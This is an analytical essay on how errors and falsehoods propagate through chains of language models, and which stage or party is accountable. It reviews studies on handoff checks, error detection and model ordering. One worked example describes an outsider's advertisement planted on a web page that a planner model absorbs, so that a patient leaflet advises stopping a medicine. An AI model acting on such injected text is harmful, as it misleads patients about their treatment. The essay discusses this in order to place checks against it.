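# Which Stage Answers for a Falsehood in a Chain of Different Language Models

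## The chain, its faults and what accountability means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. Many AI systems pass a document through several of these models in turn, such as one that plans, one that drafts and one that restyles. This kind of system is a chain. Each step, in which one model works in one role, is a stage, and a handoff is the point where one stage's output passes to the next. If the final text contains a falsehood, the people who run the chain have to find out where it entered and which stage should have stopped it, and anyone it harmed will want to know who answers for it. These are separate questions, but the word "accountable" is used for all of them.

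### Why builders split the work

The division of labour is older than language models. Reiter's 1994 paper *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* compared five programs that generated English from data or queries. Their builders held different linguistic theories but had arrived at much the same design. One module settled the content, another planned the sentences (which words, which references, what to group together), and a third, for surface generation, produced the grammatical wording. Information flowed in one direction only. This design was attractive because it was easier to build and debug. N modules in a one-way line need N − 1 interfaces, whereas connecting every module to every other takes N(N − 1). Reiter granted that the line handles some things badly, since an early module may depend on what a later one will do, but all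 five systems used it anyway. Reiter and Dale's *Building applied natural language generation systems* divided the same work into six tasks.

The planner, which chooses the content, does what older systems called content determination. The drafter, which writes the content out, covers most of the rest. The stylizer, which changes tone or wording, has no exact counterpart in those systems. The closest is the part of sentence planning that joins short sentences or replaces a name with a pronoun, and Reiter's *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* notes that such operations do not change the information content. A rule that merges two sentences about a patient's blood pressure and blood sugar can do little more than merge them. But a language model told to make a paragraph friendlier writes the paragraph anew, and nothing in the mechanism keeps the content fixed.

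Builders who give each stage a different model usually say it saves money, because a cheaper model can do the easy steps. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *AgentRouter*, trained a small classifier to pick a model for each step of a longer task. Over 2,400 test runs, it cut spending by 72 percent and kept 97.3 percent of the quality, and only 14 percent of steps needed the strongest model. *Dr. MAS* (2026) reports a 41.8 percent saving on search tasks from keeping a larger model as verifier and using smaller ones to search and answer. Both figures compare a mixed chain with the same chain running on the larger model throughout, and neither comparison includes the option of having no chain.

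Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, did include it. Let α be the chain's output volume relative to a single call to the strong model, r the cheap model's price relative to the strong one's, and f the share of the chain's output that the cheap model writes. Counting output alone, the chain costs less than the single call when

α[(1 − f) + f·r] < 1, or equivalently f > (α − 1) / (α(1 − r)).

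On 135 coding tasks, a planner, coder and reviewer all running on the strong model cost 3.2 times as much as one call and solved no more tasks. That chain had α = 2.95, which with r = 0.025 puts the threshold for f at 0.68. Zettl and Gosmar then moved planning and review to the cheap model, which wrote 74 percent of the output. This was above the threshold, so the chain should have cost less than the single call. Instead it cost 1.27 times as much and solved 8.1 percentage points fewer tasks. The cheap model reasoned at greater length, which raised α to 4.10 and the threshold to about 0.78. Self-contained coding problems are very different from a medical leaflet, but the result shows that splitting a task can't be presumed to save money. Cost is a good reason to mix models when a chain is needed anyway.

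Differences in skill are another reason to mix models. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports that models have distinct strengths by role, and that mixed chains often gave the best accuracy for their cost. There is less evidence for text generation itself. In *Are Multi-Agents the new Pipeline Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems?*, Osuji, Timoney and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the older pipeline with language-model agents and found no significant advantage over a single prompt. They attribute this to their simple dataset, which is plausible because human raters gave both systems more than 6.9 out of 7 on every criterion. They also used the same model in every role, so the experiment did not test whether mixing models helps.

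The last reason, length, is probably the strongest of the three. If the material exceeds what a model can take in at once, a single call has to work from a truncated or pre-selected part of it. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, point out that several steps over smaller pieces avoid that loss, but that every step is another opportunity for an error to arise and spread.

### A leaflet with three kinds of fault

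Suppose a hospital uses a chain to write patient leaflets. A trial report says that a drug "may cut readmissions by roughly 12 percent in adults under 65". The planner reads the report, along with a web page about the drug, and copies the finding into its plan intact. The drafter writes 21 percent. The stylizer, told to be clear and warm, drops "may" and "under 65". The web page also contains a planted advertisement urging patients to give up another medicine. The planner adds this to the plan as another point to cover, and the later stages keep it. The finished leaflet says that the drug cuts readmissions by roughly 21 percent for all patients and that they should stop taking the other medicine.

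The 21 percent is an *unsupported claim*, meaning that the source text, here the trial report, does not support it. A claim is one self-contained statement that a reader can check. Under Metropolitansky and Larson's usefully strict standard, the source must strongly imply the whole claim, so that a careful reader would infer it without outside knowledge. The promise to patients of every age is also unsupported.

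The advice to stop a medicine is a *value violation*, meaning content that breaks the rules of conduct set for the system. Any sensible hospital would forbid a leaflet from telling patients to stop a medicine without first sending them to a doctor, even if stopping were right for some readers. The same sentence is also *injected content*, meaning text that an outsider planted in material the chain reads, in order to change what the chain says or does. The labels can overlap because they separately describe a sentence's relation to the source, its relation to the rules, and how it got in. An injected sentence praising the manufacturer, for example, might be true and break no rule.

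The hospital also has to decide what counts as source text. If that includes everything the planner read, it includes the web page, and a source then fully supports the advertisement.

A summary can add a true claim that its source doesn't support, or repeat a false one that it does. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people annotate machine summaries of 500 BBC articles. One system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. But more than 90 percent of the additions that went beyond the article were wrong, so missing support was a good warning of falsehood, at least with the models of 2020. If the trial report contains a misprint, a leaflet that faithfully repeats it will be false, and comparing the two documents won't reveal the error.

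*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference formally. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in the answer. On the faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if it contains any c that R does not support (R ⊭ c). On the factual criterion, it fails only if R contradicts c (R ⊨ ¬c), or if c is a specific, checkable statement and untrue. The leaflet's 21 percent fails both tests. The missing "under 65" is harder to judge because the quoted finding does not cover older patients. If the drug works just as well for them, extending the claim to them passes the factual test but still fails the faithfulness test.

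A checking model can easily apply the wrong criterion. Valjakka and colleagues asked seven models to label answers that people had already labelled for factual correctness. With a faithfulness-style prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 110 of one generator's 300 answers as faulty even though the human annotator had accepted them. A prompt that spelled out the factual criterion reduced that number to 20. Their criticism concerns question answering, and they accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries. It is surely the right target for the leaflet, because the trial report is the leaflet's only basis for any statement about the drug.

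### Four questions in one

"Who is accountable for this leaflet?" can mean which stage introduced the fault, which stage could have detected it, which stage had the means and permission to correct it, or which person or firm answers to the patients. For this leaflet, these questions have different answers.

| Fault | Origin stage | Who could have detected it | Who could have corrected it | Who answers to patients |
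|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 percent instead of 12 | Drafter | Any check with the plan or the trial report to hand; the stylizer had only the draft | Drafter; a later stage only if its instructions let it change figures | The hospital, perhaps with the firm that supplied the chain |
| Loss of "may" and "under 65" | Stylizer | Only a check that runs after the stylizer | Stylizer on a second pass, or an editor after it | The same |
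| Advice to stop a medicine | Planner, which let in an outsider's text | Planner, which alone had the web page; later, any check against the report or the hospital's rules | Planner, by leaving it out; a later stage only if it may delete content | The same, and the outsider if anyone can find them |

People tend to forget the permission column. A stylizer given the trial report might well detect that 21 should be 12, but if its instructions are to change only the tone, it would still have to leave the number alone. Those instructions are reasonable, since a stylizer free to alter figures could make correct ones wrong.

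Automated methods for assigning blame can name different stages. Metropolitansky and Larson look for the stage where a claim lost its support, which for the wrong figure is the drafter. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes roles into account and assigns the failure to a later verifier if its job was to catch the mistake and it missed it, because the system could still have recovered until then. If the hospital had placed a fact-checking model after the drafter, and that model had passed the 21 percent figure, the first method would name the drafter and the second the fact-checker. Both answers are useful, since one leads to repairing the drafter and the other to improving the checker. Even with a rule and complete records, the choice takes judgement. The experts who labelled failures for Chen and colleagues reached a first-round agreement of 0.72 on the responsible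 component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out similar distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who identified four senses of responsibility: causal (who brought the outcome about), role (whose duty it was), capacity (who could understand the norms and control their own conduct) and liability (who pays compensation or is punished). The causal, role and liability senses fit the leaflet example closely, but capacity fits only loosely, because Hart meant it as a trait of persons, whereas a stage's permission to edit is a setting that somebody chose.

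Only people and organisations can appear in the last column of the table. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself and may face sanctions. A drafter model can produce an explanation on request, but nobody can sanction it. Blaming only the drafter is what Cooper and colleagues call using the computer as a scapegoat. The accountable party doesn't have to be the one that caused the harm. It may be whoever has the money to compensate, the knowledge to explain or the senior position. Helen Nissenbaum, one of the paper's co-authors, had earlier advised keeping this duty to answer separate from legal liability to compensate, which has its own rules.

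When several firms each run a stage, the question of which stage failed is again tied to the question of which party is responsible. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) combines the two: "at which step, under whose control, did the fault enter". Responsibility is hardest to assign for the planted advertisement. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists developer, operator, user, agent and tools as links between a model and a harmful act, finds none of them obviously responsible, and warns that attackers can deliberately exploit that confusion.

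### Where a check can go

The earliest place to check for a fault is the stage where it originates. The drafter can compare its figures with the plan before passing the draft on, or the planner can discard anything on a web page that reads like an instruction. A check here can use all the material the stage had, but a model reviewing its own work may repeat its mistake.

A handoff check tests one stage's output before the next stage receives it. In the system Osuji and colleagues built, separate inspecting agents received each stage's instruction, input and output after it ran, and could send the work back, with a limit of three attempts per stage. Without the original source, a handoff check can detect only errors introduced by the stage it tests. In the hospital's chain, comparing the draft with the plan would expose the mismatch between 21 and 12. It would miss the advice to stop a medicine,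 because the planner put that advice in the plan and the draft reproduces it faithfully.

A final check tests only the finished text. Given the trial report and the hospital's rules, it could in principle catch every fault in the leaflet, including those introduced by the stylizer, which no earlier check can catch. But errors tend to become harder to detect as they move down a chain, and a final check does not show which stage introduced them. For this reason, Metropolitansky and Larson call detection in the final output necessary but not sufficient. Comparing that output with every intermediate text to find the source is not easy, because one process they studied produced more than 100,000 such texts.

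The remaining place for a check is ordinary program code outside the models. A few lines can extract every number from the leaflet and block publication if any of them is missing from the trial report. Code applies the same test every time, and the wording of an advertisement cannot persuade it to skip the test. But it matches text literally. The wrong figure of 21 percent would pass if the report said the trial ran at 21 hospitals, and a search for the words "under 65" would reject a leaflet that correctly said "aged 64 or younger". Code can also enforce permissions, which the models cannot do for themselves, for instance by keeping the planner off the open web.

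How well a check works depends largely on what it receives, wherever it sits in the chain. *Audit Without Verification* found that an accountability layer, a model that reports on the rest of the chain, accepted a substantial share of the false alarms passed up to it. The layer also rarely raised a problem that no earlier stage had flagged, and no stage in the hospital's chain flagged anything.

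## A wrong figure planted in a four-stage financial report

Company accounts are useful for testing whether errors become harder to detect as they move down a chain, because each figure is either right or wrong. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a four-stage chain that answers questions about company filings. A researcher collects the figures, an analyst calculates from them, a writer turns the analysis into prose, and a reviewer reads and approves the prose. The researcher and analyst together act as the planner, and the writer acts as the drafter. The reviewer, like the hospital's stylizer, works without the source text. The stages ran on Google's Gemini, so they differed in role rather than in model.

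The questions came from *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), a set of 10,231 questions about companies listed in the United States, each with a correct answer, the passage that supports it and a page number. Singh and Pawar ran 140 of these questions through their chain and had a program falsify two or three numbers per question at the researcher stage, 346 in all. The program raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent, and moved percentages by 3 to 12 points. Planting the errors removed the usual difficulty in assigning blame, because Singh and Pawar knew the stage where each error began and the correct value.

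### Boeing's costs at each stage

Singh and Pawar use the example of Boeing's cost of goods sold in 2022. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher passes on $71.2 billion. Anyone with the accounts can still find the mistake by looking up one number. The analyst then calculates from the wrong figure that costs rose by 8.3 percent. To refute that, a checker has to find the costs for two years and redo the calculation. The writer uses the growth rate in a narrative about the company, and a checker has to guess which numbers the narrative rests on before looking anything up. The reviewer sees a coherent paragraph, has no filing to compare it with, and approves it. Singh and Pawar call these four conditions Raw Fact, Derived, Narrative and Invisible.

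The mechanism is believable, but the example doesn't fit the accounts. Boeing (2023) reported costs of $53,969 million for products and $9,109 million for services in 2022, which add up to FinanceBench's answer of $63,078 million. The same two lines for 2021 add up to $59,237 million, so the true rise was 6.5 percent. Calculated from the false figure, it would be 20.2 percent, not the example's 8.3. The false cost is also higher than Boeing's entire revenue for the year, which was $66.6 billion. An analyst who did the division correctly would have produced a growth rate suspicious enough to check, so calculating from a wrong number can reveal the error as well as hide it. The example's error is also smaller than the experiment allowed. The figure of $71.2 billion is about 13 percent too high, and the program's rules required it to change dollar amounts by at least 15 percent.

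### How far detection fell

Singh and Pawar measured detection after every stage in two ways, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge and with a numeric matcher, a program that looks for the errors by comparing numbers.

| Text tested | Errors found by the GPT-4o judge | Errors found by the numeric matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's output | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's output | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's output | 53.2% | 65.0% |
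| Reviewer's output (the finished report) | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Detection fell by 21.1 points for the judge and 24.8 for the matcher. Most of the loss came when the analyst turned the figures into calculations, which lowered detection by 11.6 points for the judge and 18.8 for the matcher. After the reviewer's pass, detection fell only 2.3 points further for the judge and rose slightly for the matcher, even though this is the stage where an error is supposed to become invisible.

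The judge or the matcher still found 76.3 percent of the errors in the finished report, so "invisible" is the wrong word for most of them. Of the 346 errors, 244 were detectable at every stage. Singh and Pawar describe the loss of detectability as nearly irreversible, but in their own listing, 23 of the 93 errors that were visible at the start and missed at some later stage were detected again further on. They also write that every error was detectable in the researcher's output, but seven first became detectable at a later stage.

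Part of the decline may come from a writer leaving a figure out rather than disguising it, since no instrument can find an error that is no longer in the text. When the chain ran without any check, 39.3 percent of the planted errors did not survive to the end. Those that a later stage had dropped were harmless. But an error reworded as "costs rose sharply" would still mislead a reader, and a count that relies on recognising numbers could easily miss it and group it with the dropped errors.

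Singh and Pawar had four other models judge the researcher's output, and the share of errors they found ranged from 51.4 percent (Llama 3 70B) to 87.0 percent (Qwen3.5). They extrapolate that even Qwen3.5 would find only 60 to 65 percent in the finished report, but today's best models are stronger than any they used. A stronger model would still have difficulty without the filing, because a cost that is 20 percent too high is plausible for a large company. False percentages were much easier to spot, because adding several points to a percentage often makes it absurd. Three of the four models found at least 95 percent of them.

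These rates come from chains that do calculations. The 21 percent in the hospital leaflet isn't used to calculate anything, so it doesn't become harder to look up at later stages.

### Placing a check and permitting a correction

In the study's main comparison, 60.7 percent of the planted errors survived into the finished report when the chain had no check. With a final check, 58.4 percent survived, and with a check at each of the three handoffs, 16.2 percent did. Handoff checks also left 96 of the 140 reports free of planted errors, compared with 28 without them. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether there are any.

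That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because the two kinds of check differed in more than their position. A handoff check marked the values it had refuted and told the next stage to use corrected figures. The final check was not allowed to correct anything and had no later stage to instruct, so any errors it found stayed in the report. Eight fewer errors survived with the final check than without it, but this is probably chance. Nine errors that survived the run with handoff checks disappeared from the run without any, which suggests how much two runs of this chain can differ.

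A fair test of placement would vary position and permission separately. Singh and Pawar's experiment fills two of the four cells.

| | May only report errors | May have errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Checks at the handoffs | Not run | 16.2% of errors survive |
| Check on the finished report | 58.4% of errors survive | Not run |

The matcher's results give a rough estimate for the bottom right cell. Suppose an editor had followed the reviewer and corrected every error that the matcher could find in the finished report. The matcher found 67.1 percent, so at most 32.9 percent would have remained, and fewer if some of the undetected errors had already dropped out. On that estimate, permission to correct accounts for at least 25 of the 42 points between the final check and the handoff checks, and position for at most 17. The estimate favors the final check because it assumes perfect repair,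 and it applies one experiment's detection rate to another. Early checks may well be better, but the experiment can't show by how much, and the reported gap is almost certainly too large.

The design also favours early checks because every planted error entered at the researcher stage, before all three checks. A check right after the researcher would miss the leaflet's wrong percentage and missing age limit, which both arose later. Errors also don't always build up along a chain. In some chains of different models, unsupported claims become fewer from stage to stage. Singh and Pawar advise builders to prioritise the check after the researcher, which is sound advice for chains whose errors mostly arise at the start.

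An experiment in mathematics comes closer to isolating what permission adds. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that reads a model's derivation as the model writes it. The program picks out equations and tests them by putting numbers into both sides. If the results differ, it deletes everything the model wrote after that equation, adds a note saying the line is wrong and giving the two values, and lets the model continue. It never supplies the right step, and it can interrupt a model at most three times per problem.

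On 2,700 problems, each attempted five times, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points across three models. Elimelech and colleagues also applied the same test to completed answers that the models had written without interruption, to see what happens to a detectable error when nobody acts on it. Intervening raised accuracy by 6.0 to 10.2 points among answers with such an error and hardly changed the rest. The gains are real but modest, since a model that detects a wrong line still has to work out the right one.

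### Corrections that the next stage did not carry over

The same difficulty appeared in the financial chain. The three handoff checks together caught 266 of the planted errors, or 76.9 percent. In 87 of those cases, the next stage removed the false figure without supplying the correct one. These cases count as successes in the survival figures because the false number did not survive. A gap is better than a fabricated cost, but a reader looking for Boeing's cost of goods sold would still not find it in the report.

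Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for most of the drop in quality scores, from 4.44 without handoff checks to 3.93 with them. Their evaluator scored each report's internal consistency and had no access to the true values, so a coherent report built on $71.2 billion would score higher than one that suppressed the figure and left a gap. Singh and Pawar expect a measure that included accuracy to reverse the ranking, which seems likely, although they did not build one.

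The corrections may have been lost because models don't fully act on feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at a problem. After each failure, a second model that knew the answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy usually rose for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what full use of the feedback would have achieved. Jiang and colleagues attributed more of the remaining failures to models not acting on good feedback than to poor feedback. The strongest model they tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so the size of the effect is out of date.

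The general point still holds for newer systems. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by typing commands. When an agent's own tests indicated an error, the error was real 92.65 percent of the time on average. Across the ten agents, how often an agent then repaired the error had a correlation of 0.98 with its final accuracy.

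A simpler explanation for the 87 cases is that the handoff check left a note on the refuted value, and the next stage had to infer the right figure from it. A program that tests a number against a reference value already has the right number and could insert it. Singh and Pawar recommend something close to this and expect it to recover most of the lost corrections. It would work best straight after the researcher, when the only change needed is to replace $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion. After the analyst, the growth rate would also have to change, and after the writer, the story might have to change too. This is a better argument for early checks than the survival figures are, because it doesn't depend on a final check that could not act.

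### Multiplying the escape rates

Singh and Pawar offer a formula for predicting how many errors get through a chain with handoff checks. Let sₖ be the share of errors that escapes the check at handoff k. For a chain of n stages, which has n − 1 handoffs,

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁.

They put the escape rates at 24.6 percent after the researcher, 48.3 percent after the analyst and 89.3 percent after the writer. Multiplied together, these rates give about 10.6 percent, but the measured survival rate was 16.2 percent. They attribute the difference to values that the checks missed because a stage had rounded them, converted the units or rewritten "$71.2 billion" as "71.2B".

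Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate describes the errors that reach a check undetected, or if an error missed by one check is no more likely to be missed by another. The study's totals show that neither condition holds. The check after the researcher caught 261 errors, or 75.4 percent, and missed 85. If the check after the analyst had caught 51.7 percent of those 85, the two checks together would have caught 88 percent of all the errors. But all three checks together caught only 76.9 percent. The two later checks caught just five of the 85, so about 94 percent of what the first check missed got past both of them, whereas the formula implies 43 percent.

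The checks together therefore missed 23.1 percent of the errors, more than twice the predicted 10.6 percent. Only 16.2 percent survived, evidently because some of the missed errors dropped out of the text by themselves, so comparing the prediction with that figure makes the formula look more accurate than it is.

This is to be expected when the same program runs three times, because if it fails to recognise "71.2B" once, it will probably fail again. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, warns about the most common form of this arithmetic, where every stage succeeds with probability p and a chain of n stages succeeds with probability pⁿ. The formula gives a rough sense of the risk, but stages that reuse each other's output do not fail independently. Singh and Pawar use their product to predict survival of roughly 8 to 12 percent in a chain of six stages with checks. Their totals give little support for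 that prediction, because the second and third checks were almost redundant.

Singh and Pawar cite the escape rate of 89.3 percent as the reason final checks fail, so it needs particular caution. At that rate, the check on the writer's output caught 10.7 percent of the errors. Without handoff checks, the judge had found 53.2 percent in the writer's output, and the matcher 65.0 percent. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the earlier checks had already removed most of the errors that could be found. In that case, the low catch rate is largely due to the success of the earlier checks and is weak evidence of how well the remaining errors were hidden.

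### The reference values

The handoff checks were ordinary program code that made no model calls. They took about 0.9 seconds in total and accepted a number if it was within 2 percent of a reference value. The experiment had reliable reference values because FinanceBench supplies the correct answer and the passage behind it, and because Singh and Pawar knew each number's original value before they falsified it. Having these values probably explains why only 0.4 percent of the cases the checks flagged (about one in 266) were false alarms.

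A bank that runs such a chain has the filing but no correct answer to compare against. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026), an analysis by a small firm, tested how well a program can catch wrong figures using only the filing. It used 1,617 real numerical answers from older models to FinanceBench questions, 31.2 percent of them wrong according to human reviewers. The program flagged any answer whose figure did not appear on the page that FinanceBench cites as evidence. It caught 57.4 percent of the wrong answers, but fewer than half of the answers it flagged were wrong. When it searched the entire filing instead, it caught only 3.6 percent of the wrong answers. A typical filing contains 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 on the cited page, so almost any wrong figure matches a number somewhere in the filing.

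Some correct figures do not appear even on the right page. Tesseract Academy found that 32 of 51 numerical answers in FinanceBench are missing from the cited evidence because they have to be calculated. It then tried accepting any figure that simple arithmetic on the page's numbers could produce, but this accepted 629 of the 638 figures missing from the page, including many wrong ones. So a bank that knew which page each figure came from could usefully check the researcher's output, but most of what the analyst writes would have nothing on the page to match.

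Some systems do have reference values for part of what they write, such as an agreed price, a permitted discount or a patient's identity. Elina, whose company develops the Maat software, used it to check handoffs against written requirements containing such values in six simulated workflows. Of the 94 times the software halted a chain, 35 (37 percent) were false alarms caused by faults in the checking code. If those halts count as failed work, the checked chains did worse than the unchecked ones in four of the six workflows. The first version of the paper reported gains in all six, partly because three of the scoring programs counted any early halt as a prevented error. The experiment was small and used one model throughout, but it is a more realistic guide to false alarms than the 0.4 percent figure.

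Code can check only the arithmetic without a reference value. If the analyst has to write out the division behind every growth rate, a program can repeat it. That check would have rejected the Boeing example, because $71.2 billion is not 8.3 percent more than $59.2 billion. In Tesseract Academy's data, answers with arithmetic that did not work out were wrong 91 percent of the time, although the test flagged only 1.4 percent of answers. The same program would have accepted a rise of 20.2 percent, which is a correct calculation from a false cost. Catching the false cost requires the 2022 figure from the filing and a way to match it to the right number in the text. A chain could make that match possible by passing along every figure in a labelled field with its source, a design that Singh and Pawar mention as an alternative but did not test.

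## Three different models in a row, with fewer unsupported claims and fewer facts

Most of the planted errors in Singh and Pawar's financial chain survived when nothing checked them, but a 2026 experiment on chains of different models seems to conflict with that result. The more models a text passed through, the less unsupported material it contained, although it also became slightly less accurate.

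The chains combined OpenAI's GPT-5.3, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and Meta's LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, an older model from 2024. Each chain answered a prompt on one of ten topics, among them photosynthesis, vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. The first stage received only the prompt, and each later stage received the prompt and all earlier answers, which it refined. Half of the 500 chains had two stages and half had three, so the researchers had 1,250 outputs to score.

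These chains had no source text. The researchers checked claims against a store of reference facts, so "unsupported" here is closer to "untrue or impossible to verify" than to "missing from the trial report".

### From claims to a score

A program split each output into claims and looked for each claim in the reference facts. A judge model then gave the claim a probability for each of five labels: correct, unsupported inference, fabricated fact, logical contradiction, and inconsistency with the context. A weighting turned the five probabilities into one number per claim, qⱼ, which is near 0 if the claim is probably correct and near 1 if it probably isn't. For an output with n claims, the judge's score is the average:

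H = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

The researchers combined this with the result of the reference comparison and called the total a hallucination score, after the field's usual word for content a model makes up. An output in which every claim is mildly doubtful could score 0.27, so that score doesn't mean that 27 percent of the claims are false.

The amplification factor is the last stage's score divided by the first stage's. A factor above 1 means the text got worse along the chain, and one below 1 means it got better. In the three-stage chains the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.645. In the two-stage chains it fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.837. The factor doesn't measure how high the scores are, so a chain that went from 0.10 to 0.12 would have a factor of 1.2 and still end with a much lower score than these chains did. Average scores differed more between topics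 than between the first and third stages, ranging from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes.

### What happened to the claims

Factual accuracy, the agreement between an output's claims and verified facts, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-stage chains, but only from 0.795 to 0.790 in the two-stage chains. The loss is small, but the paper's significance test suggests it isn't just chance (p = 0.012 for the average change at a handoff).

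Both measures can fall together because a later stage can make a claim less suspect without correcting it. Suppose the hospital's drafter writes that the drug cuts readmissions by 21 percent, and the next stage changes this to "can help some patients stay out of hospital". A judge now has less to object to, but the leaflet no longer includes the finding. The researchers suspect that later stages in their chains similarly dropped valid details or replaced specific statements with safer, vaguer ones.

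They also matched each claim with the most similar claim in the next output and recorded what had become of it.

| Fate of the claim | First handoff | Second handoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| Weakened (less suspect, but not corrected) | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Preserved error | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Amplified error | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
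| Overcorrected (right before, spoiled or needlessly removed after) | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Turned into a different claim | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

On average, the next stage corrected or weakened 54.6 percent of the claims, amplified 7.3 percent, and deleted or overcorrected 15.2 percent. More than a third of the claims in the first group were only weakened. The 15.2 percent is hard to interpret as a loss of facts, because the count doesn't separate deletions of true claims from deletions of false ones, which are improvements.

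The table also leaves out correct claims that stayed correct, so it can't show how much of the correct material each stage damaged. Measuring that requires separate counts of how often a stage corrects a wrong answer and how often it makes a right one wrong. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* provides these counts for a different kind of chain.

The researchers compared the three-stage chain with simpler systems. A single model had a hallucination score of 0.417 and an accuracy of 0.792. Asking it to reason step by step changed these to 0.398 and 0.801. Retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents before it writes, reached 0.352 and 0.815. So the chain had the lowest hallucination score and the lowest accuracy, while retrieval improved on the single model on both measures. Another table in the same results lists retrieval at 0.333 and 0.798,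 which supports the same conclusion but makes the exact margin doubtful. If a hospital already has the trial report, giving it to the model is a more obvious first step than adding two stages.

The design also included chains of five and seven stages, and chains with errors planted in the early outputs. These would have allowed a direct comparison with the financial experiment, but the results section gives no figures for either.

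### The model that came last

A more serious problem with the main results is that GPT-5.3 evidently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. GPT-5.3's average score over the whole experiment was 0.417564, exactly the same as the average first-stage score over all 500 chains. LLaMA's average was 0.272413, the same as the third-stage average. The remaining scores fit the same pattern.

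The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 therefore compares GPT-5.3 at the start with LLaMA at the end. It could come from refinement, or LLaMA could simply write text that gets a lower score from this scorer. The single-model baseline can't distinguish these explanations, because it has the same score and accuracy as GPT-5.3 in first position. Telling them apart requires a missing test in which LLaMA answers the prompt alone. If it scored 0.27, the two earlier stages contributed nothing to the result.

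A smaller set of runs, in which the researchers tried all six orders of the three models, provides a partial answer.

| Order of the stages | Final hallucination score | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA | 0.263 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3, LLaMA | 0.271 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.3, LLaMA, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| LLaMA, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.304 | 0.781 |
| LLaMA, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3 | 0.326 | 0.789 |
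| DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA, GPT-5.3 | 0.338 | 0.791 |

Every chain that ended with LLaMA scored lower than every chain that ended with DeepSeek-V3, and those all scored lower than the chains that ended with GPT-5.3. The averages were 0.267, 0.295 and 0.332. Position also matters, since GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it went first and 0.332 when it went last. Reading two earlier answers seems to have lowered its score by about 0.086, and replacing it with LLaMA in last place lowered the score by another 0.065. By this rough estimate, a little over half of the improvement comes from refinement and the rest from the choice of last model. The results don't include the number of runs for each order. The first order in the table was also used in the main experiment, where it scored 0.272 rather than 0.263, so differences of about 0.01 mean little.

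Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had an accuracy of about 0.790, almost the same as GPT-5.3 had as the first model, even though their hallucination score was much lower. Chains that ended with LLaMA lost about two points of accuracy. So the loss of facts along with unsupported claims seems to come mostly from LLaMA rather than from chaining models in general.

A study of clinical tasks supports the idea that the last model matters most. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared single models with three kinds of group. In each kind, several copies of a model proposed or debated answers, and a final copy, the aggregator, wrote the result. The tasks included medical exam questions and questions about patients' discharge notes. Jang and colleagues scored the claims in the written reasoning as well as the answers.

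Of 36 comparisons between a group and a single copy of the same model, 12 showed a clear difference in hallucination. The group hallucinated less in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and more in eight, spread over the other three models. But groups did better on the task itself in 23 of the 36 comparisons, so a better answer isn't evidence of sounder reasoning.

Jang and colleagues then kept the text that copies of Qwen3-32B had written and changed only the aggregator, from Qwen3-32B to GPT-5.4-mini. On the exam questions, the share of claims that contradicted medical knowledge fell from 0.093 to 0.043, and the share of claims that no reference could confirm or refute fell from 0.167 to 0.112. Alone, GPT-5.4-mini had scored 0.042 and 0.110. It did about as well with Qwen's drafts as without them, which suggests that the earlier stages neither helped nor harmed it much.

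In that experiment, the aggregator could see the original question and any patient notes and could rewrite everything, whereas the hospital's stylizer can do neither. A builder who puts a cheap model last because restyling looks easy may be saving money on the stage that most influences the final text.

### What each stage can see

Most of the planted errors survived in the financial chain, and the order of the models can't explain why. The obvious difference is that each stage there received only the previous stage's text, whereas the three-model chains passed on the prompt and every earlier answer.

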